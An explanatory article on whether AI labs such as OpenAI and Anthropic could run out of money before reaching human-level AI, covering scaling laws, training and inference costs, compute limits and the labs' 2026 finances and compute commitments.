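# Could AI labs run out of money before they reach human-level AI?

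## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. All three want to build human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). The labs have relied heavily on scaling, which means using more data and more compute (computing power, and the chips that supply it) with broadly the same method.

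Analysts at Morgan Stanley expected about $2.9tn of spending on data centres by 2028, according to Milmo's Guardian article *‘We could hit a wall’* (January 2026). Some critics see the whole AI boom as a single bet that ever greater spending on LLMs will produce human-level AI before investors stop paying, and they think investors may well stop first. Some of them add that no alternative to LLMs will be ready by then, because other lines of research will have been short of money.

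Labs spend compute on training models and on inference, which means running a finished model each time somebody uses it. Training takes thousands of chips weeks or months, as they adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. A lab pays for training before the model has earned anything, and has to pay again for the successor. Inference costs rise with use, because every token (the small piece of text by which the industry measures and prices AI use) takes up chip time. An extra heavy user of an LLM can therefore cost a lab a lot, while an extra user of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing.

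### Where a dollar goes

In March 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round of $122bn. Amazon put up $50bn of it, and the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put up $30bn each, according to Zitron's *What Happens If OpenAI Dies*. Investors get shares for their money, at a price that implies a value for the whole company (its valuation). OpenAI owes no interest on the money and never has to repay it. Investors gain only if somebody later pays more for the shares, for instance after an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the general public. They don't always hand over all the money at once. Amazon sent $35bn of its $50bn around the end of July, and SoftBank paid in instalments until October.

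Labs get money from customers as well as investors. They often report their sales as run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. OpenAI multiplies its last four weeks of sales by 12. When a company is growing fast, its run-rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run-rate was $21.4bn, while its revenue for the year was $13.07bn. Both figures come from leaks.

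If a customer pays a dollar and the inference for that customer costs 60 cents, the lab has a gross margin of 40%, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The remaining 40 cents goes toward training, salaries and everything else, and investors cover any shortfall. A company's cash burn is the cash it spends beyond what it takes in. Its runway is the time until the cash is gone if it raises no more, so a lab with $60bn in the bank and a burn of $30bn a year has a runway of two years. OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in 2026 and another $40bn in 2027, according to company forecasts that leaked to The Information and that Dina (2026) relays in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. An operating loss is a different measure, since it can include pay in shares, which dilutes existing owners' stakes but uses no cash.

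Much of the dollar then goes to a cloud company. Zitron (2026) reports in *Running Dry* that Microsoft alone booked $10bn from OpenAI in the quarter it reported in October 2026, counting both compute and its cut of OpenAI's revenue. Labs often promise such payments years ahead through compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future computing power. The lab often owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. Zitron estimates, largely from analysts' notes, that OpenAI must find more than $800bn by the end of 2030. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's total at roughly $800bn after reading its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before its IPO.

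The biggest cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent), are called hyperscalers. They buy chips and build data centres to rent out. This is capital expenditure, spending on things that last for years, and Amazon's was heading for $220bn in 2026. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure, and Zitron noted in August that it had turned negative at both Amazon and Google. But unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the hyperscalers have large profitable businesses outside AI.

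Nvidia is at the end of this chain of spending, but it has also put $30bn back into OpenAI. A dollar that Nvidia invests in a lab can return to Nvidia as a chip sale, so critics call such deals circular. Real chips change hands, and money from outside customers also enters the loop, but the deals tie the companies' fortunes together because a lab that stops paying hurts Nvidia as both a seller and a shareholder. In June 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that trouble at OpenAI would spread to Nvidia and to the data-centre companies Oracle and CoreWeave (Stan, 2026, *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain*). By November, when Nvidia had an interim chief executive, Marcus was calling the chip maker the "bank" behind the boom and doubting that it would keep lending (Marcus, 2026, *Game over, man*).

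### The argument in five premises

1. Progress by scaling needs spending that grows steeply from one generation of models to the next.
2. Sales will not cover that spending in time.
3. Outside capital is limited, and investors are impatient.
4. So the money may stop before human-level AI arrives.
5. Because labs and investors neglected other approaches, nothing is ready to take over.

Premise 4 follows from the first three only with an added claim about timing. If the money lasts until 2029 and human-level AI arrives in 2028, the labs can still reach it even if premises 1 to 3 are all true. The claim that other approaches have been neglected is also separate, and it matters because that neglect would make a pause much longer.

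Few people hold all five premises. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts the steep costs, the late sales and the limits of capital, but thinks the technology is real. In *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, a New York Times essay of January 2026, he writes that most people use AI for free and can switch to a rival at no cost. He expects that to change, and the labs to become profitable, once a model is so well adapted to its user that leaving it would hurt. He doubts that OpenAI can survive until then, and his bet was that it would run out of money within eighteen months. But he also expects a company such as Microsoft or Amazon to absorb it, and he does not think its failure would count against AI. The description of a podcast he co-hosts, Mallaby and Patterson's *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India's AI Summit*,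 presents the risk as an OpenAI bubble rather than a broad AI bubble. So Mallaby worries about the financing of AI but predicts the failure of one company, and he does not use premise 5.

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, thinks the AI labs' business is unsound. He argues that OpenAI's costs rise with its sales, so growth doesn't fix its finances, and he thinks much the same of Anthropic. He especially stresses that capital is limited. He estimates that OpenAI must raise between $100bn and $200bn nearly every year until 2030, and that few investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank can provide that much. His argument doesn't depend on whether LLMs could one day match people.

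Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks the problem is the labs' method. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, estimated that about half a trillion dollars had already been bet on scaling and called the idea behind it unlikely to succeed. He also shares the commercial worry that if all the labs use similar techniques and data, none can keep a technical lead, and price wars will reduce profits. He was also early to argue for premise 5. When news came out in 2024 of a planned $100bn computing project for OpenAI, Marcus, in *The Second Worst $100B Investment in The History of AI*, predicted that it would delay AGI by drawing talent away from other approaches. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he argues for alternatives that include neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, and world models,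 which represent how things in the world behave. He has a stake in such alternatives, since he ended another post, *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, with an appeal for investors in them. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, concedes that the high valuations lasted a lot longer than he expected.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, complains about funding more directly, saying in Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* that the industry is "just betting everything on copying GPT". He still thinks AGI could come within a few years, probably by going beyond scaling current LLMs. He also praises the diversity of approaches at Google DeepMind, which suggests that some work on alternatives is under way.

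The claim combines two arguments that partly conflict. Mallaby and Zitron think the money will run short, while Marcus and Goertzel think it is going to the wrong approach. If scaling could never have reached human-level AI, a funding collapse does not prevent it, and might even free people and chips for something better. If scaling would have got there with a few more years of money, neglecting other approaches was a smaller mistake than Marcus and Goertzel suppose. The five premises are most consistent with a view in between, where scaling provides some of the progress needed and the rest requires new ideas that nobody has funded.

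### Who disagrees, and where

Hardly anyone disputes that costs rise steeply. In an early interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the most expensive models then cost about $100m each. He expected $1bn models the next year and perhaps $10bn ones in 2025.

The claim that sales will come too late is much easier to defend for OpenAI than for the labs as a group. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls Anthropic profitable. On his reading of its filing, the company has raised $141bn, still holds $131bn, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of 2026. He excludes an $80bn accounting loss that arose when a rising share price forced the company to revalue notes. Two critics, Zitron and Marcus, attribute Anthropic's one profitable quarter to cheap compute from Elon Musk. Dina, citing the Financial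 Times, gives Anthropic an operating loss of $567m for the latest quarter. OpenAI lost $13.5bn over the same three months, about 24 times as much.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that capital is so scarce. He tells Milmo that the sums are large but not impossible, since oil and gas extraction runs at $600bn a year. Still, in *How will OpenAI compete*, he finds that OpenAI has no clear competitive lead. Blakeley (2026), by contrast, argues in *OpenAI's doom loop* that little money is left, since hyperscalers have already sold more than $350bn of bonds this year and big technology companies make up a large part of many investors' portfolios. McDonald (2026), in *When good money goes bad*, warns that capital from investors impatient for growth is dangerous, and worries about this more than about the amount available.

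In the autumn of 2026, investors were evidently still willing to fund frontier labs, but had become more selective about which ones. Anthropic raised more than $100bn in its November IPO, during a slump in AI shares. (That is Dina's figure; Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, gives $81bn.) OpenAI sought $30bn that season, had raised $11bn by late October, and in early December was still trying to complete a reduced round of $20bn.

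Amodei is the most interesting opponent of the claim that the money will stop too soon, because he half agrees with it. He expects "geniuses in a data center" within a few years, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary of his February interview. But he won't buy compute as if he were sure of it, because he thinks a lab that spends too heavily on that expectation could go bankrupt just before it comes true. Fortune (2026) reports his reasoning. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could soon reach $1tn, but data centres take a year or two to build, so the company would have to order them now. If it ordered $1tn of compute a year and took in only $800bn, it would go bankrupt. The same would happen if its forecast of the growth rate were off by one year.

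Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, says in Milmo's article that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" and that a financial crash would follow, but he considers this the less likely outcome.

Evans also rejects the idea that the boom is a bet on human-level AI. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital has written that nothing short of AGI will justify the investment now proposed for the coming decade. Evans argues that AI can pay by remaking advertising, search and software, whether or not AGI arrives. If Evans is right, the labs could miss human-level AI and still make their investors rich.

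### Four kinds of failure

"The bubble bursts" can mean at least four things: a lab runs out of cash, AI shares crash, the growth of compute slows, or nobody reaches human-level AI. The title of Smith (2026), *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails*, distinguishes two of them. Any of the four can happen without the others, as we can see from the example of Northlight, an invented lab that rents its chips from a cloud company.

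- **Only the cash runs out.** Investors refuse Northlight another round and the cloud company buys it cheaply. AI shares barely move, new data centres keep opening, and the same researchers reach human-level AI under a new owner.
- **Only the shares crash.** Interest rates jump and AI shares halve, a month after Northlight raised enough cash for three years. The data centres already under contract open on time and the research carries on to its goal.
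- **Only compute growth slows.** Power companies cannot connect new sites fast enough. Northlight has plenty of cash, AI shares hold up because existing chips earn higher rents, and better methods make up for the missing hardware.
- **Only human-level AI fails to arrive.** Northlight sells coding and office tools at a profit, its backers do well, data centres multiply, and the models still cannot do a large part of what people do.

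One failure can lead to another. A share crash makes it harder for a lab to raise its next round, and a lab that defaults leaves a cloud company with chips it must rent to someone else and debts to service. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, tells Milmo that damage could also spread through several debt markets at once if AGI does not appear on the expected timetable, because data-centre builders have borrowed from all of them.

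## Why does each advance cost more than the last?

The premise that scaling needs steeply growing spending goes back to a measurement. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its developers add compute:

L = a · C^(−α)

Here L is the average error the model makes in predicting the next token, C is the compute used for training, and a is a constant. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the error. Researchers call this kind of relation a scaling law, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) lists others for classifying and generating images.

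In early published results, a model's error was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so it fell slowly as compute grew. At that rate, cutting the error by 10% would take about 8 times the compute (0.9^(−20)), and halving it would take about a million times (2^20). These figures are now out of date, but they explain why labs expected early on that each step would cost several times as much as the one before.

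In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recipe. Kaplan's team had recommended enlarging the model faster than its training data, while Hoffmann's found that the two should grow at an equal pace. The later formula also has a floor. In simplified form it is

L = E + a · C^(−α)

where E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure whether "She ordered a" will continue with "coffee" or "taxi". Suppose E makes up 80% of a model's error today. Then no amount of compute can halve the total, and cutting it by 10% means removing half of what compute can still reduce.

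Error is a poor guide to what a model can do, though. It is an average over all tokens, so the few tokens that decide whether a program runs barely affect it. Abilities can also jump while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI.

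The length of the tasks a model can complete is closer to what customers pay for. The testing organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share a training method. Over a 10,000-fold range of training compute, each doubling of compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, though the growth levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

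After 2018, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, grew at nearly the same rate. A tenfold rise in compute, together with better algorithms developed over the same period, came with tasks roughly ten times as long. By the 2020 formula, the same tenfold rise cuts prediction error by only 11%. Small reductions in error therefore don't show that scaling has stopped producing useful gains. But even measured by task length, steady progress requires compute to multiply every year, so each advance still costs more than the last.

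### What the largest training runs cost

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold (*Trends in AI* dashboard, 2026, updated 5 November). The largest run it knew of in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Labs have disclosed little since early 2025, so the trend is less certain for the newest models.

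Better chips cover part of this growth. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so 5-fold growth requires spending to rise about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49). Epoch estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Earlier estimates were lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put the growth at 2.4-fold a year and projected the first $1bn run by the start of 2027. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) put it at nearly 3-fold and raised the prospect of trillion-dollar runs by the end of the decade.

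Training GPT-2 cost about $50,000, GPT-3 $2.1m and GPT-4 $41m, according to Epoch estimates cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, puts current frontier runs at about $500m in compute and the next generation at $1bn to $10bn. Amodei's early forecast of perhaps $10bn models in 2025 was evidently too high, at least for single runs. Jeetu Patel, the president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, says training a frontier model now costs $3bn to $5bn, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a brief August 2026 item from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. His figure falls within the report's next-generation range but has weaker support.

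Suppose a training run costs $0.5bn today and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year. It would reach $1.75bn after one year, $6bn after two, $21bn after three and $75bn after four. At 2.4-fold a year, the same run would cost $17bn after four years. A $75bn run would use up more than half of the $122bn funding round that OpenAI announced in March 2026. A lab also has to pay for much more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024.

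### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, labs put most of a model's training compute into pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. They then began to add a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math exercises. Training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each question can take far more inference compute.

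RL initially used little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours for RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its first two major reasoning models, o1 and o3. Such increases are cheap at first. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the whole training bill by 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the bill by 5.5.

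Labs can't save the money by skimping on pretraining either. In the controlled experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's pretraining error strongly predicted how well it did after RL.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that RL scales poorly. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he estimates that RL compute must typically grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. He based this on charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. In one pair, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL gave roughly half the improvement, so it would need about twice as many tenfold increases in compute to match inference.

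Ord's explanation, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, is that RL gives a model very little to learn from. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in RL it may write a million tokens on a hard task and learn only whether it passed or failed. For such tasks, Ord estimates that RL provides about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

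He concluded in October 2025 that large RL scale-ups would soon be impractical, and that most further gains from reasoning models would have to come from longer reasoning. If he is right, the labs' finances get worse, because a lab can spread the cost of training over all its users but has to pay for longer reasoning on every question.

The experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which took more than 400,000 chip-hours, support Ord in part. They found that a model's success rate under RL follows an S-shaped curve:

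R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after the model has used an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. Beyond the steep middle part of the curve, extra compute raises R by less and less, and no amount raises it above A.

But the curve describes one model trained by one method on fixed data. When the team changed the method to do the model's last calculations at higher numerical precision, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. The team could closely predict the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first half. A lab that can make such predictions can drop a poor method before spending much on it.

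Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning productive. But it questions the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord took his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. It also notes that the best recipe from Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as a standard older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

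By November 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The rise was still linear a year after Ord's warning. The index doesn't show how much of the rise came from RL, since labs were also using longer reasoning, better methods and bigger runs. Ord may well be right about how little each unit of RL compute improves a model, but the slowdown he expected had not appeared. Whether he is right to worry about inference bills depends on how fast they fall for a given task.

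### Cheaper abilities, larger bills

Epoch AI's reply to Ord estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that requires a $50,000 run of a model this year would cost $500 two years later. Epoch warns that the trend may overstate the ability of small models, which tend to do better on tests than in other uses.

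The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has also been falling for years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Estimates of how much algorithmic improvements contribute to this are rough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a two- to sixfold gain in efficiency each year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- to eightfold, depending on the method and the models compared, but its uncertainty intervals range from no gain to tenfold.

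Efficiency gains may also depend on scaling itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which all the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed only about eightfold at a small scale. At the amounts of compute used in 2023, switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, would alone reduce it about 350-fold. That switch accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from balancing model size and data as Hoffmann's team had advised. If this is right, past efficiency gains came from a few big ideas that help mainly in large training runs, and a lab that stopped scaling could not count on efficiency improving at the same yearly rate.

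If better algorithms cut the cost of training 3.5-fold a year and better chips cut it 1.49-fold, a given level of ability becomes about five times cheaper to train each year. A model that costs $500m to train now would cost under $100m to match in a year and less than $20m in two.

Total spending rises anyway because labs use the savings to build better models. A lab with a flat budget would gain about fivefold a year in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A rival that also buys enough chips to increase its raw compute fivefold a year would gain about 17-fold. Falling behind is dangerous when customers can switch easily. Not every new model takes a bigger training run, though. GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it outperforms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But algorithmic research also uses compute,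 since researchers have to test their ideas, so a tight budget might slow the efficiency gains too.

Similarly, people give models more and longer work as inference prices fall. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) also claims in its headline that mid-tier models offer 90% of the flagships' capability at a sixth of the cost. Even if every user switched to a model at a sixth of the price, a 25-fold rise in volume would roughly quadruple the total bill.

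### Why compute growth must slow around 2030

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 3,000 times larger in five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes that extrapolation, but it also cites forecasts that there will be enough energy, chips and data for a 125-fold increase by 2030. Over five years, that is about 2.6-fold growth a year, so "the trend can continue until 2030" may mean much slower growth than fivefold a year.

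One reason to expect a slowdown is that frontier labs have taken a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two labs start from a 20% share and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

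At that point, keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year. From perhaps $1tn in 2027, which Epoch reckons is almost 1% of world output, three doublings would bring it to $8tn in 2030. Epoch thinks such spending would be feasible only if AI were already accelerating economic growth dramatically.

Electricity is another limit. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres' power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling each year, it would pass 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, so OpenAI alone would be using enough electricity for about three times the number of homes in the United States.

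A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each further tenfold increase in compute lengthens the wait between starting a project and selling the product. Investors who are unsure of their returns will want to see how one generation sells before they pay for the next.

Labs have also been getting more out of their chips by training for longer, but that option is nearly used up. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier labs will reach this length around 2027. From then on, a lab that wants to keep scaling at the same rate has to buy or rent more chips.

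The date of the slowdown is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues infer from OpenAI's spending projections, which leaked in 2025, that the company's compute growth will slow from about 2028. Epoch also expects a change within a few years, based on its analysis of chip shares, although its November dashboard projects that present trends will continue through 2030. All these estimates assume that investors remain willing to pay. If sales disappoint, the slowdown could come much sooner, well before chips or power run short.

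If capital expenditure stopped rising, compute would still grow, though more slowly, because data-centre owners would keep adding chips for years and newer chips would do more for the same money. Even with a fixed amount of compute, labs could keep training new models and use better algorithms to improve them.

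## How long can OpenAI and Anthropic keep paying?

Compute can keep growing only while somebody pays for it. Unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have no rich parent company. OpenAI had much higher sales than Anthropic in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's sales were 70% higher than OpenAI's and its losses were far smaller.

Anthropic had to publish its accounts because it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has not published its accounts, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

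| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.07bn (leaked accounts) | $2.5bn in the first nine months (filings) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn (press report) | $17.0bn (filing) |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | about $13.5bn (leak) | $0.57bn (filing) |
| Cash burn | $45bn expected in 2026 and $40bn in 2027 (leaked company forecast) | operations brought in $3.9bn in the first half of 2026, before capital expenditure (filing) |
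| Cash held | not published | $146.6bn on 30 September, including an unused credit line (filing) |
| Money raised | $122bn in the round of March 2026 (announcement), about $11bn in the autumn (leak) | $141bn by October 2026 (filing), $117.6bn in November (announcement) |
| Compute commitments | $856bn of planned spending (leaked projection, July 2026) | $900.9bn, about half of it due by the end of 2030 (filing, 10 November) |

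OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That is about 80% more than it had forecast, which implies an earlier forecast of about $25bn. Anthropic's third-quarter figures come from a 2 November amendment to its prospectus, which Rijo (2026) details in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Auditors had not yet checked those figures.

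Leaks about Anthropic give some idea of how far to trust the leaks about OpenAI. In late October, Mowshowitz relayed a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8bn and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. The actual figures came out a week later and were $17.0bn and 15%, so the leak was nearly right about revenue but four percentage points too low on margin. OpenAI's own statements to investors have varied more. According to Landymore, it told them in September that its run-rate revenue would be $50bn, nearly $20bn less than it had told them a month earlier.

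Even allowing for large errors in the figures, the two companies are in very different positions. In the third quarter OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic spent $1.03. OpenAI's operating loss in that quarter was larger than all the operating losses in Anthropic's history combined. From its founding in 2021 to October, Anthropic used up only about $10bn of its investors' money, which is how much OpenAI expects to use up every twelve weeks.

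### Why Anthropic's loss can be $80bn or nothing

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Most of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose Northlight, the invented lab, borrows $1bn on notes that will convert into 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. A year later the shares are worth $500. Northlight now owes its lenders shares worth $5bn, so its accountants record a loss of $4bn, although no cash has left the company. The more investors think Northlight is worth, the bigger the loss. When the notes convert, the debt disappears, and the loss falls on Northlight's earlier shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company.

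Franzen (2026) explains in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that changes in the value of such notes and similar instruments made up $72.4bn of Anthropic's loss. Other non-cash charges on financial instruments added $8.7bn. Together these items slightly exceed the whole net loss. Most of the $23.3bn net loss in the third quarter has the same cause, and neither loss shortens Anthropic's runway.

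Anthropic's operating result excludes the notes, but it also comes in two versions. Under standard accounting rules, the company had an operating loss of $693m in the first half. Its adjusted result, which excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions, was a profit of $1.62bn. In the third quarter, it had a standard operating loss of $567m and an adjusted margin of 15%, which works out at a profit of about $2.5bn. Most of the third-quarter gap is a $2.0bn non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

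The adjusted version is a better guide to how long the cash will last. But it makes the company look stronger than it is, since staff might demand cash instead of shares if the share price fell. OpenAI's $13.5bn loss includes pay in shares, so the fair comparison is with Anthropic's standard loss of $567m.

Both versions include $5.0bn that Anthropic spent in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which costs it much more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Saving 12% of that would have eliminated the quarter's operating loss. Anthropic attributes part of the $3.9bn cash inflow to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, and that part may not recur.

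### What the commitment totals count

Anthropic has been signing long contracts to replace its expensive short-term compute. Published totals differ widely because they include different contracts.

- $475bn is the minimum for future cloud computing in the October prospectus, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for at least $390bn of it.
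- $750bn adds contracts to lease chips. One lease alone comes to $125.2bn in rent over five years.
- $895.4bn is the total of purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November, including contracts signed after the end of September.
- $900.9bn is the updated total from the amendment of 10 November, with payments running to 2045, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

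A total of $518bn also circulates. Like any figure well below $900bn, it must leave out some contracts or predate them.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) points out that $213.8bn of the $895.4bn belongs to agreements that a party can still terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. Without these, about $680bn remains. However, the $895.4bn excludes an estimated $150bn to $175bn of payments under agreements with no fixed price. Adding these payments to the full $895.4bn brings Anthropic's obligations to more than $1tn.

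OpenAI's totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, spoke of about $1.4tn over eight years. The company later lowered its target to about $600bn by 2030. In July 2026 it showed investors projections of $856bn in compute spending. If that covers 2026 to 2030, as the cash forecasts in the same presentation do, it comes to $171bn a year, which would return OpenAI to roughly the $175bn a year implied by Altman's figure.

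Another figure in circulation for OpenAI is $750bn. OpenAI has not published a list of its contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any of these totals it must legally pay and how much it only plans to spend. The best available comparison is of spending through the end of 2030, for which Anthropic has contracts worth $451.6bn and OpenAI has plans for $856bn. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before then.

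### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from companies that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had committed to about $10.8bn of future purchases at the end of June. Anthropic has to pay $70.7bn in the year from 30 September.

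A fixed compute contract can turn a fall in demand into a loss. For example, a lab with sales of $100m, a fixed compute contract of $60m and other costs of $20m would make a profit of $20m. If customers then cut their use by 30%, sales would fall to $70m and the lab would lose $10m, because it would still owe $60m for compute. If it could hand back the unused chips, its compute bill would fall to $42m and it would still make a profit of $8m.

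Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users. Prices are also under some pressure. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

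So far, customers have stayed and spent more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. But a customer that can multiply its use by nine in a year can presumably reduce it quickly too. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum and no right to cancel.

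Anthropic's supply contracts give it a little flexibility over when it pays. It owes Google at least $121.3bn, Amazon $110.0bn and Microsoft $44.9bn whether or not it uses the computers, but Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Payment is therefore delayed if a data centre opens late. But Anthropic can't simply stop paying one supplier, because it warns investors that failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements too.

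### Raising money in a falling market
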